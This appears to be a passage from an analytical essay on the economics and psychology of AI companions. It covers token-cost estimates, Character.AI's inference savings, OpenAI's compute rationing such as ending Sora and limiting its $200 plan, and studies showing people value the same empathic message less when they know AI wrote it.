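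The table is based on assumed round prices, roughly in line with those in 2025: $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for a large commercial model, $0.10 per million read or written for a small open model, and a tenth of the normal reading price for stored text. The lower rows are for a companion that reads 50,000 tokens of past conversation before every reply.

| Text taken in before each reply | Large commercial model | Small open model |
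|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens, reprocessed each time | $38 | $1.17 |
| 4,000 tokens, mostly stored | $8.70 | $0.18 |
| 50,000 tokens, reprocessed each time | $432 | $14 |
| 50,000 tokens, mostly stored | $48 | $1.49 |

With a short memory and stored text, serving the heavy user costs $8.70 a month on the large model. If the model's price doubled, the cost would be $17.40, still less than a $20 ChatGPT Plus subscription. A more typical user with three sessions a week would cost about $1.90. Long memory is the expensive part, which is a reason to have the model look up a few useful notes instead of rereading everything. These figures cover only running the model, and a company also pays for staff, safety work and advertising.

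Best of AI's *Optimizing AI Inference at Character.AI* reports that the companion company has cut its serving costs 33-fold since late 2022, and that leading commercial services would charge 13.5 times what it spends to run its models. At that ratio, the $38 in the table would be less than $3. In AMD's *Character.AI case study*, an executive credits AMD's chips with halving the cost per token. Both sets of figures come from companies with a commercial interest in them, but neither saving required a more capable model.

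#### If the frontier stopped

Existing models would continue to work if nobody trained a better one. *How DigitalOcean and AMD delivered a 2x production inference performance increase* mentions that Character.AI runs on Qwen3-235B, a large open model that anyone can download. Downloaded copies would still exist if its developer went bankrupt. Users of a closed model have less protection because the company can change or retire it at any time.

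Higher chip rents would still raise the cost of running old models. But even if the small model's costs rose tenfold, serving the heavy user in the case with a short memory and stored text would cost $1.80 a month. A limit on scaling is therefore unlikely to price people out of text conversations. It could matter much more for video companions and agents that work all day.

### Which products companies cut

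A company short of computing power can also ration it. The clearest case is OpenAI, which announced in March 2026 that it would end Sora, its video app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) notes that Sora was using significant compute while all the leading AI companies were short of it. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told employees that the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). OpenAI also stopped handling shopping purchases.

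City AM's *OpenAI sharpens its focus as Sora falls and funding web tightens* reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, spoke of "hard choices" about where to use computing capacity. Consumers still brought in about 60% of the company's revenue, but business demand was growing faster.

More rationing followed in September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and gave a handful of business customers access first. A week later, the company stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200-a-month plan because it lacked capacity, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*. Astra can fill in forms and navigate web pages as a person would, which may help explain the shortage. The plan returned later that month with half the usage at the same price, as Pyyny (2026) reports in *OpenAI raivostutti maksavat asiakkaansa*. It had offered 20 times the usage of the $20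 plan for ten times the price, so halving the allowance removed the discount for heavy use.

This is good evidence that labs short of compute put business customers ahead of some consumer products, but much weaker evidence that companionship is at risk. Sora made video, which takes far more compute than text, and the $200 plan was for very heavy users. Existing subscribers kept their accounts, and OpenAI's head of product said the company had chosen the smallest step that would keep access as broad as possible.

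OpenAI's decision to shelve its planned erotic chatbots indefinitely was the closest thing to a cut in companionship. Parekh, citing the Financial Times, attributes the decision to concerns among staff and investors. OpenAI also faces lawsuits from families who say that relatives harmed themselves after long conversations with ChatGPT. Companies may well restrict emotional conversation for legal reasons even when they have plenty of computing power to provide it.

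In *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, Albergotti (2026) points out that always-on assistants will be costly for OpenAI to provide. A club that wanted an agent to spend its day organizing meetings would have to compete for computing power with users whose agents write software, and it couldn't pay as much as a bank.

### The same reply with a different label

Some limits on AI's social role might remain even if computing were free. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* cites a meta-analysis in which AI's short supportive messages outperformed people's by 0.55 standard deviations, mostly in studies that hid who wrote them. But knowing that a message came from AI lowers its value.

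Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues tested this in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). According to Hebrew University's Psychology Department, the more than 6,000 participants in the nine studies rated the same AI-written messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. The effect appeared with several language models, short and long replies, and different delays. It came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants also rated replies lower when they suspected that a human had used AI to help write them.

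*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, finds that people still tend to prefer human empathy overall, even though AI words it better. A stronger model could improve the wording further, but its responses would still be labeled as AI unless companies hid the label. The penalty appeared with several models, so it is unlikely to be a flaw of one system, though the studies didn't test whether it shrinks as models improve.

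The wording may also have less room to improve than it seems. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) finds that replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama and Qwen models tend to follow a template. That is fine for a single message, but someone who receives the same kind of sympathy every night may start to notice the template.

#### Care that someone could have withheld

Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that participants in Rubin's research would wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot. It attributes this to their belief that a person has put time and emotional effort into the reply.

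According to a further philosophical argument, care has to come from someone who could have withheld it. A friend who listens for an hour could have spent that hour on something else, so listening shows that you matter to them. An AI companion's reply isn't evidence of this, because it answers everyone at any time. On this view, a larger model would choose better words but still wouldn't show that you matter, because it would also answer everyone.

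The argument is strongest for friendship, where much of the value comes from being chosen, and weaker for comfort. A patient can find a night nurse's visit comforting even though the nurse is paid to come when called. People also felt less lonely right after 15 minutes with a chatbot that would have talked to anyone.

A developer could program an AI companion to be busy sometimes or to refuse. This would make its attention scarce, but the companion would still give nothing up by paying attention, and a user who knew that would have little reason to feel chosen. It would also be rather cruel to do this to a lonely person for the sake of realism.

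An AI's lack of a stake in the conversation can be an advantage. Someone ashamed of a gambling debt, for example, may want a listener whose opinion of them doesn't matter. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports experiments in which people expected AI to be less judgmental than a human stranger, by 0.71 standard deviations. Between 63% and 76% chose to share an emotional experience with AI instead of the stranger.

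#### Whether attitudes could change

The preference for human care may also fade as people get used to AI. In two of those experiments, people chose either AI or a human as a partner, and were then randomly assigned to talk for five minutes with AI or another participant. Afterward, 70% of those who had talked to AI wanted AI for a future conversation of this kind, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The effect also appeared among people who had first chosen a human.

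The 28-day ChatGPT trial found a slower change of the same kind. Among people assigned to discuss personal matters, the share willing to take a personal issue to AI rose from 32% to 43%, while the share willing to take one to a human fell from 83% to 72%. Neither share changed much among people assigned other topics. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, the personal conversations probably caused the difference.

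These are stated preferences, and nobody tracked whom the participants called when something went wrong. A large majority still wanted to talk to a human at the end. People may also become more willing to use AI without coming to value its care the way they value a friend's. But if attitudes are changing, contact with existing models is changing them, and a halt to scaling wouldn't stop that.
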